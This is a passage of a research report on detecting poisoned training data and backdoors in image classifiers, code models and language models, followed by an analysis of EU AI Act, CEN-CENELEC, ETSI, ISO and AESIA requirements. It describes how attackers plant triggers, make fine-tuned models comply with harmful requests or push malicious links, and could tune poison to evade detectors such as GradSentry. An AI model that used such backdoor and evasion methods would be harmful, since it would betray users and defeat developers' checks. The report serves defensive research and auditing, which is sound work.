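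Unequal class sizes are a serious problem for most detectors. *RPP* compares 13 detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 in which nine classes have a hundredth as many images as the tenth. Confusion training found none of the poison in seven of ten attacks, and ASSET never found more than 21.9% of it. The noise-based detector found between 52.2% and 100%, with false-positive rates of 3.4% to 24.9%.

An attacker can also make the trigger smaller than the theorem requires and compensate by poisoning more images. In one such attack, which poisoned a tenth of CIFAR-10, the detector still found 99.7% of the poisoned images when the classes were the same size. When the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest, it found only 46.5% and wrongly flagged 23.0% of the clean images.

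## Results on code, language models and medical images

Most of the results so far come from classifiers for small photographs. A model that generates text has no classes, because nearly every training example has a different output. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SCAn all compare examples that share a label, so without labels a defender must find a substitute or treat the whole dataset as one class. Treating it as one class makes poison harder to detect, because the poisoned examples are a smaller share of the class and the clean examples vary more. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), the simpler method of removing trigger words that correlate strongly with a label also needs labels, so it works only for text classification.

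The other obstacle is dataset size, because most detectors need a model trained on the suspect data. Training one on 50,000 small pictures is affordable, but developers of large language models would need a very expensive training run just to inspect their data. Pan and colleagues showed that ASSET can search unlabelled images, but their largest dataset had only about 128,000 images.

### Chest X-rays

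Medical images usually have labels, so the older detectors need little adaptation. Tamang tested spectral signatures and activation clustering on PneumoniaMNIST, which has 4,708 training X-rays of 28 by 28 pixels, labelled as normal or pneumonia. The attack put a small white square on pneumonia X-rays and labelled them normal. With 1% of the dataset poisoned, it succeeded 98.9% of the time.

Activation clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned examples on average at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. At the 10% rate, poisoned examples made up 28% of the target class, below the 35% limit that had caused the method to fail on CIFAR-10 at the same rate.

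Tamang also combined the two detectors into one score, which gives equal weight to an image's spectral percentile rank within its class and to whether activation clustering flagged it. The combined score had an AUROC of at least 0.996 at every poisoning rate, while spectral signatures alone fell from 0.986 at 1% poisoning to 0.940 at 5% and 0.894 at 10%.

However, much of this improvement comes from correcting a problem created by ranking within classes, which had also lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10. With this dataset's class sizes, even a perfect ordering within each class would reach an AUROC of only about 0.986, 0.941 and 0.900 at the three rates. Spectral signatures were already close to these limits.

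A stricter rule flags an image only if both detectors do. This can remove false positives, but it can never raise the detection rate above that of either detector alone, and it may lower it. Tamang reports this comparison for only one run, with 5% poisoning. In that run, activation clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images and flagged no clean ones. Requiring both detectors to agree reduced the detection rate to 61.7%, or 145 images, without improving precision.

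The cut-off explains this loss. Tamang counted an image as spectrally flagged only if it ranked in the top 10% of its class. The target class held 1,449 images after poisoning, so at most 145 could qualify, and all 145 were poisoned. Both detectors had worked, but the cut-off excluded the other 90 poisoned images. At 10% poisoning, the same cut-off would limit the detection rate to about 36%.

Tamang ran controls on unpoisoned data, which many detection papers omit. In five runs, activation clustering flagged none of the 4,708 X-rays, although it had raised false alarms on clean CIFAR-10. The controls are a weak test of spectral signatures, because that method ranks some images at the top of every class even without poison. They also cover only one X-ray dataset, and a collection from several hospitals might split into uneven clusters more easily. All these results come from one author testing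 his own tool against a conspicuous trigger.

### Insecure code without a trigger

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested whether existing detectors can find insecure examples that an attacker has planted in the training data of a model that writes code. Each training example pairs a description of a programming task with Python code that performs it. The attacker leaves the description unchanged and replaces the secure code with vulnerable code that does the same job. The attack uses no trigger, so it is not strictly a backdoor. The attacker hopes that the model will learn to write vulnerable code for ordinary requests similar to the poisoned ones.

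Improta trained three models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5, on 1,200 examples, with 0% to 20% of them poisoned, and tested three detectors. Spectral signatures and activation clustering analyze the models' representations. Semgrep, a static analysis tool, compares code with a list of known unsafe patterns and needs no trained model.

*Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. The *F1 score* combines precision and the detection rate, and is high only if both are high. The table gives the results for spectral signatures on CodeT5+, the model on which they worked best. For comparison, the last column gives the F1 score of a detector that flags every example.

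| Poisoned | Spectral signatures: detection rate | Precision | F1 | Semgrep: detection rate | Precision | F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 14% | 0.19 | 58% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 21% | 21% | 0.21 | 61% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 15% | 25% | 42% | 0.31 | 61% | 68% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 0.34 | 62% | 80% | 0.70 | 0.33 |

At 20% poisoning, spectral signatures barely beat the useless detector, partly because they flagged only about 120 examples when 240 were poisoned. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have found only half of the poisoned examples. But half of the examples they flagged were clean. On CodeBERT, which wrote the worst code, the method's F1 score never exceeded 0.07.

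Activation clustering did little better. Improta tried four versions, and the best F1 score was 0.40, on AST-T5 at 20% poisoning. The false positive rate on unpoisoned data varied widely between versions. With CodeT5+, one version flagged 61% of the examples and another flagged 1%.

Semgrep found about 60% of the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate. Its F1 score rose mostly because more of the dataset was poisoned. It raised 91 false alarms on the unpoisoned data, but only 38 after the attacker had replaced 240 secure examples with insecure ones. This implies that 53 of those 240 secure examples, or 22%, had triggered an alarm, compared with 4% of the rest. Semgrep apparently flags some code partly because it does something security-sensitive, even when the code does it safely.

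These results show that representation-based detectors are unreliable when poisoned examples share no trigger. The results are weaker evidence about backdoors in code, where a trigger might leave a stronger signal. Improta measured the quality of the generated code but did not report an attack success rate, so it is unclear how much harm the missed examples would have done. The dataset is small, and one author ran all the tests.

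### Tuning spectral signatures for code

Spectral signatures can work on code when the attack uses a trigger, but the result depends heavily on the settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* tested the method on models that summarise Python functions in English. Every poisoned example had the same false summary, saying that the function loads safely from the disk. The attacks used three types of trigger: a fixed piece of code that never runs, randomly varied code that never runs, and variable names adapted to each function. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded 100% of the time, even with 1% of the data poisoned.

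The researchers varied three settings. They scored examples along the top k directions of variance instead of only the first, with k between 1 and 50. They took the representations from CodeBERT or CodeT5, and they removed 10% or 15% of the data. They tested each of the 28 combinations on three triggers at three poisoning rates. These 252 experiments took 1,260 hours on A100 graphics processors. A developer tuning the detector on a large language model could hardly run a search this large.

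Earlier work on code usually set k = 10 and removed 1.5 times as many examples as had been poisoned. The paper calls this setting suboptimal in six of nine scenarios, although its results show a lower attack success rate with another setting in only five. The choice of setting sometimes made a large difference. With 5% of the data poisoned by the varied code, attack success after retraining was 100% with the usual setting and 4.3% with the best one. But at 10% poisoning, this attack's success rate was 99.0% even with the best setting.

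The best value of k depended on the poisoning rate, which a defender does not know. At 1% poisoning, attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when k was at least 10, compared with 97.8% when k was 3 or less. The paper recommends a small k at higher rates, but the evidence is weak. The average difference was 6.4 percentage points at 5% poisoning and 1.5 points at 10%, well within the reported uncertainty.

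The researchers suggest estimating the poisoning rate from the model's test score. If the test data contains the same poison, a heavily poisoned model scores unusually well because it has learned to produce the attacker's fixed summary. This method might detect a poisoning rate of 10%, but at 1% the score hardly changed.

To compare settings without retraining, a defender also needs a measure that predicts attack success. Across the experiments, the detection rate predicted the defence's success poorly, with a rank correlation of only 0.31, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The share of the remaining data that was clean did better, at 0.76, partly because it also reflects how much of the data was poisoned to begin with. But a developer with an unfamiliar dataset cannot compute either measure.

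A small test with Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave mixed results at 1% poisoning. Raising k from 10 to 50 lowered attack success from 100% to 50% for the varied code and from 25% to 12.5% for the adapted names, but left it at 100% for the fixed code. All the rates are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they come from very few test examples. Several research groups have tried spectral signatures on code, but the comparison of these 252 settings comes from one team.

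### GradSentry: scoring examples by their gradients

Developers usually adapt a language model by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, use the existing model to inspect the new data before any fine-tuning. Their detector therefore needs neither labels nor a model trained on the suspect examples. It works as follows:

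1. Run one training example through the model and compute its gradient for the final layer, the matrix that turns the model's internal representation into a probability for each word or word fragment (token). The gradient shows how the example would change this matrix during training.
2. Keep the first eighth of the gradient's rows and columns to save time, and compute the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure how strongly the gradient acts along each of its main directions.
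3. Divide each value by their sum, so that pⱼ = σⱼ / Σσ, and calculate the entropy H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
4. Repeat this for every example and flag those whose entropy is above a threshold.

H is 0 if the gradient has only one direction and 1 if it is spread equally over all 16. Two equally strong directions give 0.25, and four give 0.5. Zhao and colleagues argue that a clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so its gradient is concentrated in a few directions. Training on a poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also link the trigger to the output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

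The method draws a smooth curve through the distribution of entropies and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the curve's two peaks. If there are no two clear peaks, as might happen with clean data, it uses 0.7. The best thresholds were around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia, so the default of 0.7 could remove many clean examples with the last two.

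The main tests used Llama-2-7B and four question-answering datasets. Each dataset had between 3,401 and 5,000 training examples, 10% of which were poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, several words in different parts of the input, and input rewritten in the style of the Bible. Without a defence, the attacks' success rates ranged from 49.8% to 99.5%. GradSentry found all the poisoned examples in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and the attacks never succeeded after filtering.

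Zhao and colleagues compared GradSentry with CUBE, which clusters representations, and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients. Those two also stopped the attacks almost completely, leaving success rates of at most 0.3%. The detectors differed mainly in how much poison they missed and how much clean data they removed. On the WebQA dataset, GraCeFul missed about 11% of the poison but flagged almost no clean examples. GradSentry missed no poison there, but its F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.73 imply that it wrongly removed 8% to 10% of the clean examples. On the other three datasets, its F1 scores were at least 0.97.

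GradSentry had a clearer advantage when more than half the data was poisoned, with an average F1 score of 0.99 compared with 0.50 or less for the two clustering methods. It found every poisoned example at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%. It also did best on unpoisoned data, removing 10.6% of the examples from WebQA and less than 1% from each of the other datasets, while GraCeFul removed 47.5% from WebQA and CUBE removed 43.2% from CoQA.

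All the attacks taught the model to add a phrase to its answer telling the user to click a malicious link, so GradSentry may partly be detecting answers that are longer than usual. The gradient is a sum with one term for each token that the model learns to predict, and each term adds at most one direction. If the training loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, the gradient from a two-token answer can have an entropy of at most 0.25, and the added phrase raises that limit considerably. A fair test would use poisoned answers of the same length as the clean ones, such as a wrong name in place of the right one.

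The paper's adaptive attack does not settle this, because it kept the malicious phrase. It added harmless sentences to the question and put the first 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the phrase, and GradSentry still found all the poison. Zhao and colleagues say that their adaptive test is not exhaustive and that an attacker could instead choose the text to minimise its entropy directly. They leave that attack for future work.

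The only evidence for GradSentry so far comes from tests by its five designers, two of whom also helped develop GraCeFul. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, less than either competitor. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on fine-tuning and say that its use in pretraining needs further investigation.

### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

*Pretraining* is the long first phase in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. An attacker who had to poison a fixed share of that text would need more documents as datasets grow. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers do need to poison a fixed share. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

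The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount. For each combination of model size and data amount, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data. They ran each test three times, for a total of 72 models.

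Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, increased by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. It did not work with 100. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. Manoj and Blum had proved a similar result for their simplified model.

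The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The model with 13 billion parameters trained on about 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

Poisoned tokens made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or one in 620,000, and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. By comparison, 250 poisoned images are about 0.5% of CIFAR-10, roughly 3,000 times the share for the largest model.

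Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again largely determined the attack's success, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result.

A backdoor planted in pretraining may not reach the finished product. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. In small-scale tests by Souly and colleagues, their pretraining attacks did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that other backdoors survived such training on clean data.

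### Why the detectors may not scale to pretraining

A constant number of poisoned documents is a problem for detectors that need poison to affect the statistics of the whole dataset. If a corpus were a single class with 0.00016% poison, the lemma by Tran and colleagues would require the clean and poisoned averages to be about 1,900 standard deviations apart. A smaller gap might be enough in practice, but the top direction of variance is very unlikely to point towards so little poison. Activation clustering would have the same problem, since separating 250 documents from many millions barely improves the k-means objective.

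GradSentry scores each example separately, so its scores would not weaken when poisoned examples are rare. But 250 poisoned documents would not form a visible peak in the distribution of entropies, so it would probably have to use its fixed threshold. If it found all 250 in a corpus of a billion documents, with the lowest false-positive rate from its tests on clean data (0.06%), it would also flag 600,000 clean documents. Only about one flagged document in 2,400 would be poisoned. A developer could delete all the flagged documents without losing much of the corpus, but could not easily confirm that anyone had attacked the dataset.

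Computing time might not be the main obstacle. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per document, the search would take between 230 and 580 days on one graphics processor, and a large developer has thousands. The tests used short questions, though, and web documents would take more time. The developer would also need an existing model to compute the gradients.

Another possibility is to search the corpus with a small model. Training a 600-million-parameter model takes about a twentieth of the computation of training a 13-billion-parameter model on the same text, and Souly and colleagues found that both learn the backdoor from the same number of documents. However, they trained the small model on at most about 24 billion tokens, so it is unclear whether it would still learn the backdoor from a much larger corpus, or whether its representations would reveal the poison.

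Souly and colleagues did not test any detector, but they call for defences that work at scale against a constant number of poisoned examples. A simple filter for text quality might catch the gibberish in their poisoned documents, but an attacker who wanted a different behaviour could use readable documents, such as the English texts that switched to German. No study discussed here has shown that a detector can find poison in a pretraining corpus, even when the researchers planted it themselves.

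## What AI security standards now ask about poisoned data

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require developers of *high-risk* systems to have measures for detecting attacks on their training data. According to the National Law Review, these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

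### Article 15(5) of the AI Act

Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions for AI-specific weaknesses must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" on the training data. The same sentence covers attacks on pre-trained components, so a developer who builds on a downloaded network has duties even without a dataset to search. The article does not specify a detection method or a detection rate.

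The article requires measures to detect attacks only "where appropriate". A provider (the company that markets the system under its own name) could argue that its data needs no search for poison because its own staff took every training photograph. That argument would be much harder to make if the pictures came from the web. The article also refers to detecting attacks rather than poisoned examples, so an access log that shows an intruder changing the dataset might qualify, even if nobody has examined the pictures.

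It is also unclear who counts as an unauthorised third party. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), reproduces the article in a cybersecurity guide and counts a company's own staff as unauthorised third parties if they act outside their role. A paid data supplier is harder to classify, since it has permission to deliver the data but not to plant a backdoor in it.

Annex IV of the Act requires providers to describe their cybersecurity measures in the system's technical documentation. An assessor can learn from this description that a measure exists, but not how much poisoned data it would detect.

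No provider has to comply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for systems embedded in products. An X-ray classifier sold as part of a medical device would probably fall under the later date.

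### Why the data-quality rules do not cover poisoning

Article 10, as adopted in 2024, contains separate rules on data quality. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Providers must also manage how they collect, label and clean the data, and look for biases and gaps. These rules mainly address unintentional errors, while Article 15(5) covers deliberate attacks. AESIA likewise covers unintentional changes to training data in a separate guide.

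A dirty-label attack breaks both sets of rules, because a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is an error whether or not it was deliberate. But a check for ordinary errors could easily miss the attack. If an attacker has mislabelled 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, a reviewer who inspects 500 random images will find one or two of them on average, and none about 22% of the time. The reviewer may well assume that one or two wrong labels are honest mistakes. A clean-label attack adds no wrong labels for the reviewer to find.

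The two articles can also conflict. A provider that deletes everything its detector flags to comply with Article 15(5) could lose its only night-time photographs of traffic signs. This would make the dataset less representative, which could create a problem under Article 10.

### The draft European standard

CEN and CENELEC, two of the three official European standards bodies, are writing a standard to support Article 15(5). The draft is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence: Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). Its free public sample contains only the table of contents, the introduction, the scope and some of the definitions, so it shows which subjects the requirements cover but not what providers would have to do.

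Clause 10.1 deals with data poisoning. Its five parts are headed "Prevent", "Detect", "Respond", "Resolve" and "Control", after the five verbs in Article 15(5). Judging by the page numbers, all five parts fit on three pages, and "Detect" begins on the same page as the next part. That leaves hardly any room for a full test procedure, although the clause could refer to one elsewhere.

Three other parts of the draft matter for detectors:

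- Clause 11.4, "Poisoning resistance testing", takes up less than a page and has no subdivisions. The next clause, on adversarial testing, has separate parts on choosing attacks, on designing and running tests, and on what the attacker knows.
- Clause 11.9, "Acceptance criteria", is also shorter than a page.
- Clause 12 covers documentation of the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, of the provider's measures and tests, and of the instructions for use.

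The results for ASSET showed that how well a poisoning detector does in tests depends heavily on what the attacker knows. If the part on attacker knowledge applies only to adversarial testing, a provider could perhaps pass the poisoning test using attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. It is unclear from the headings whether that part also applies to the poisoning test.

According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. Those criteria could be fixed numbers, such as a minimum detection rate, or rules for how providers set their own limits. A fixed number would be a significant change, because neither the Act nor the other European standard discussed below contains one.

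The public definitions leave providers many options. CEN-CENELEC defines "detect" as a measure intended to identify attacks or attempted attacks on the AI system. The measure can be technical or organisational. It can rely on monitoring, the system's behaviour or characteristics of the data, and can operate during training, deployment or use. Searching the training set would fit this definition, but so would filtering the inputs of the finished model. The definition of "data poisoning" is also broader than in most of the research. It includes manipulated documents that a system retrieves while in use, which a detector that searches only the training set would miss.

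An annex gives examples of measures, but CEN-CENELEC marks it as informative, meaning not binding. Providers would not have to use spectral signatures or activation clustering even if the annex lists them.

### The status of the draft

The draft went out for comment, known as the enquiry stage, on 7 May 2026. In Germany the comment period ended on 15 July, according to the catalogue entry for the German standards institute's edition, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026). No outcome appears to be public as of early October 2026. In June, a catalogue entry for the CEN-CENELEC draft listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. If that date holds, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before their obligations begin.

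The text may change little before then. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure for AI standards, which allows the standards bodies to skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 qualifies, but if it does, a weakness that reviewers pointed out in the poisoning test in 2026 could remain in the first edition.

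The finished standard will be voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways. A provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, but only after the standard is cited in the Official Journal of the EU. The June catalogue entry still listed the draft as "Not Harmonized", so following it did not yet give providers this presumption.

### Alternative measures and no guarantee

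Two principles in the standard's introduction limit how strictly it could require a detector. Principle 3 lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. Principle 4 states that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks and that the measures do not guarantee protection against every attack.

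Principle 3 would change a requirement to use a detector into a requirement to use one or explain why not. Developers would sometimes have good reasons not to. SCAn cannot find a poisoned class in a dataset with only two classes, and the strongest-feature detector needs 100,000 trained networks. Activation clustering in its original form cannot be used on unlabelled text. In such cases, strict access control and careful choice of sources may protect the data better than an unsuitable detector.

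There is also a good argument against requiring everyone to use the same method. SPECTRE came out in 2021, and the following year other researchers presented two attacks that evaded it. If a standard had required SPECTRE, attackers would have known which assumption to violate, and standards take years to revise.

However, providers write their own justifications and have a financial interest in the cheaper measure. An assessor who doubts that an alternative works needs something to compare it with, and that comparison depends on what the standard requires a test to show. If the acceptance criteria are vague, an assessor would find it hard to reject a well-written justification.

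Principle 4 is consistent with Pichler and colleagues' proof that no detector can work against every possible attack. A standard that required such a detector would be impossible to meet. Because Principle 4 requires less, finding a backdoor would not by itself prove that a provider had broken the standard, and compliance would not prove that the dataset was clean. The draft also refers to the state of the art, so a detector that was good enough at the first assessment may not be good enough a few years later.

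### What ETSI requires of training data

ETSI, the third European standards body, has already published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), which is free to read in full. The standard covers AI systems in general, except those that academics build only for research. National standards bodies have until 30 September 2026 to adopt it. Its Estonian catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation, so following the standard apparently brings no presumption of compliance with the AI Act. In ETSI's wording, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

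The most specific requirements concern **provenance**. ETSI requires developers who train on public data to document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. It explains that poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, "if at all". The records should include at least the source, such as a web page's address, and the date and time of collection.

These records help once someone has reported an attack. Suppose researchers discover that an attacker changed a website's text for six hours one night. A developer can check whether it collected pages from that site during those hours and remove them before the next training run. The search works equally well when only 250 documents in a corpus of a billion are poisoned, where GradSentry might flag hundreds of thousands of clean ones. But the developer depends on someone else to find the attack, and recording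 the most useful details, the address and the time, is only recommended.

**Integrity** means that nobody has altered the data or model without permission. ETSI requires developers and those who manage the data to have processes and tools to track, authenticate and secure their assets and to control versions. They must also keep an audit trail that covers datasets. For model components that they pass on, developers must release cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. ETSI does not require hashes for datasets. A hash would only show that a dataset has stayed the same since the hash was calculated, so it would not reveal poison that was already there.

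The ETSI standard covers **detection** in more general terms. It requires developers to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, and to repeat them when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. On a natural reading, this requires some attempt to remove poison, but the standard names no statistical detector and sets no limit for missed poison or false positives. A developer could claim to comply by running confusion training or by asking staff to look through the pictures. People miss most clean-label poison, so the choice of method greatly affects how much the developer finds.

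Developers shall also test every model they release as part of a security assessment, and should use independent testers. No provision specifies a test for backdoors, although ETSI has a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess conformity. After release, system operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, including behaviour caused by data poisoning. This could reveal a backdoor, but only after an attacker has used it.

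### The international standard

ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), deals with the same threats. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue gives its publication date as 14 October 2026. According to its scope, it covers the consequences of attacks on AI systems and how to detect and mitigate them, which suggests guidance more than requirements. It also has some influence on European rules, because CEN-CENELEC adapted its own definition of data poisoning from a draft of the standard.

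### What the Spanish supervisor recommends

AESIA's December 2025 guide is not legally binding, but it names methods, which Article 15(5) and ETSI's standard do not. To find poisoned examples, it recommends outlier detection with Z-scores, Local Outlier Factor or Isolation Forest. It also recommends RONI, which rejects training examples that make the model worse, and STRIP, which tests how stable the model's predictions are. Neither the guide's table of controls against poisoning nor its glossary mentions spectral signatures or activation clustering.

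Some of these methods are a poor match for backdoors in images. A Z-score measures how many standard deviations a value lies from the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pixel's brightness averages 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 60. A trigger that turns the pixel white gives a Z-score of

(255 − 120)/60 = 2.25,

which is below the common cut-off of 3. A lower cut-off would flag many ordinary bright pictures.

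Local Outlier Factor flags examples whose surroundings are less dense than those of their neighbours. If 150 poisoned images lie close together and the method compares each image with its 20 nearest neighbours, all 20 may also be poisoned. The density then looks normal, and the method flags none of the poisoned images. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the data on a randomly chosen feature and treats examples that separate after fewer splits as more unusual. A one-pixel trigger changes only three of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so few of the splits would involve the trigger. Both methods might work better on a network's representations than on pixels, but the guide's table does not specify which to use.

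RONI's more basic problem is that a good backdoor barely affects performance on clean data, so the effect of any single poisoned example would be far too small to notice. AESIA also lists a targeted version, which starts from a known misclassification and looks for the training examples that might have caused it. That could help only after someone has seen the backdoor work.

The guide also recommends *bagging*, in which several models trained on different subsets of the data vote on the answer. The guaranteed defence by Levine and Feizi is similar, but it uses each example to train only one model. In bagging, the subsets are usually large random samples, so nearly all of them contain a similar share of the poison. All the models may then learn the backdoor and vote for the attacker's label.

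STRIP is the only named control designed specifically for backdoors. AESIA's example is a system that records employees' attendance from biometric data, where a malicious user might change labels to pass as a colleague. But STRIP missed most of the poisoned data in the adaptive patch attack, so this control also depends on the attacker not preparing for it.

The recommendations make more sense for tables of numbers, such as those behind AESIA's other example, a system that decides on applications for public aid. An absurdly high income would stand out in such a table. AESIA also advises providers to investigate outliers before deleting them, which reduces the risk of losing legitimate subgroups. It warns that its list of threats is incomplete, but it sets no minimum detection rate for controls. A provider could follow the guide, and document this correctly, with a method that has almost no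 chance of finding a trigger.

### The documents compared

| Document | Legal force | Is detection required? | Method or threshold | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Binding for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone) or 2 August 2028 (in products) | Yes, "where appropriate" | None | Description of the cybersecurity measures in the technical documentation |
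| CEN-CENELEC, prEN 18282 | Draft of a voluntary standard; presumption of conformity only after citation in the Official Journal | Has a clause headed "Detect"; its wording is not in the public sample | Has a clause on acceptance criteria; its content is not in the public sample | Clause headings cover circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures, tests and instructions for use |
| ETSI, EN 304 223 | Voluntary standard | Only as general "checks and sanitisation" | None | Origin and use of public training data, and an audit trail for datasets; address and time of collection recommended |
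| ISO/IEC 27090 | Voluntary; apparently guidance | Describes how to detect attacks | None in its scope | None in its scope |
| AESIA guide | Non-binding advice | Recommended | Z-score, Local Outlier Factor, Isolation Forest, RONI and STRIP; no required detection rate | Cybersecurity plan, assets and people involved, vulnerabilities and the controls against poisoning |

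## What an auditable detection requirement would have to specify

The AI Act and ETSI's standard both ask developers to do something about poisoned training data, but neither sets a detection rate. A rule that an auditor could enforce would have to be more specific. It could require any of three things:

- The developer runs a detector on the training data.
- The detector reaches a stated detection rate in a test with planted poison.
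- The developer shows that the dataset contains no backdoors.

An auditor can check whether a developer ran a detector and whether the detector passed a test, but nobody can check that a dataset is free of backdoors.

### What an auditor can verify

A developer who runs a detector has logs, code and a list of flagged examples, and an auditor with the same data could repeat the run. But these records can be complete even if the detector missed the poisoned examples. Activation clustering flagged nothing in the most heavily poisoned version of CIFAR-10 that Tamang tested. A developer with that dataset could truthfully report running an established detector and finding nothing.

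A *seeded test* provides better evidence. The assessor copies the dataset, adds poisoned examples, and keeps the list of them secret while the detector runs on the copy. The assessor can then use the list to calculate the detection rate, which applies only to the kinds of attack the assessor planted.

To show that a dataset is free of backdoors, a developer would have to rule out triggers that nobody has thought of, and the theoretical results show that no detector can do this without further assumptions. A search that finds nothing can still make a backdoor less likely. Suppose one in ten datasets from some source contains a backdoor, and a detector finds 90% of backdoors with no false alarms. If it flags nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls from 10% to about 1.1%. But a developer has no reliable figure for how often attackers poison such datasets, or for how well the detector works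 against unknown attacks.

### A draft requirement

The following draft is this report's own and does not appear in any standard. It assumes an assessor who is independent of the developer.

1. The developer records a cryptographic hash of the exact dataset version.
2. Before the test, the developer fixes the detector, its code version and settings, the network it uses, and the rule for deciding which examples to remove.
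3. The developer states where any trusted set came from, who checked it, and how it differs from the suspect data.
4. The developer states how much poison the detector assumes. The assessor plants amounts below, at and above that figure.
5. The assessor tests several families of attack, including dirty-label, clean-label and source-specific attacks and at least one designed to evade this detector. The developer does not learn the triggers, target classes or planted examples until the results are final.
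6. A run passes if the detector finds the required share of the planted examples, its false-positive rate stays below a set limit, and attack success after retraining is at most five percentage points above that of a network trained without the planted poison. The assessor reports every run and the worst result in each family.
7. The assessor also runs the detector on copies without added poison and reports what it flags.
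8. The developer runs the detector on the real dataset with the same settings, reviews the flagged examples, and records what it did with each one and why.
9. The developer repeats the test after a significant change to the data, its suppliers, the detector or the network, and after someone publishes an attack that defeats the detector.

The limit of five percentage points is a judgement, and a regulator might set a stricter one for a medical device than for a photo-sorting app. The assessor also has to delete the seeded copies afterwards so that no real model is trained on the planted poison.

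### Settings, attacks and the pass mark

A developer who can adjust the detector after seeing the results can make almost any detector look good. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, show how much one setting can matter. They tested SPECTRE against FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, with dogs as the source class and cats as the target. SPECTRE found 23.3% of the poison when it removed the 2,728 highest-scoring images in the whole dataset, and 80.5% when it removed the same number from the target class alone.

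The assessor should also check that each planted attack works when there is no defence, because stopping an attack that barely works does not show that a detector is effective. Dey and Islam tried to reproduce a version of FLIP that uses a small patch as the trigger. Its published success rate was 99.9%, but their reproduction succeeded only 32.4% of the time.

The draft requires the worst result because comparing averages can lead to choosing the wrong detector. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Yang and colleagues, SPECTRE found 86.0% of the poison on average over twelve attacks, while SAM-Beatrix, which looks for unusual relationships between the numbers in a representation, found 83.2%. But SPECTRE's lowest result was 37.5%, compared with 63.7% for SAM-Beatrix. Yang and colleagues' own method, SCR, averaged at least 98.2% on every attack in the comparison. They also designed an attack against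 SCR but report it separately in an appendix, and an auditor would want that result alongside the others.

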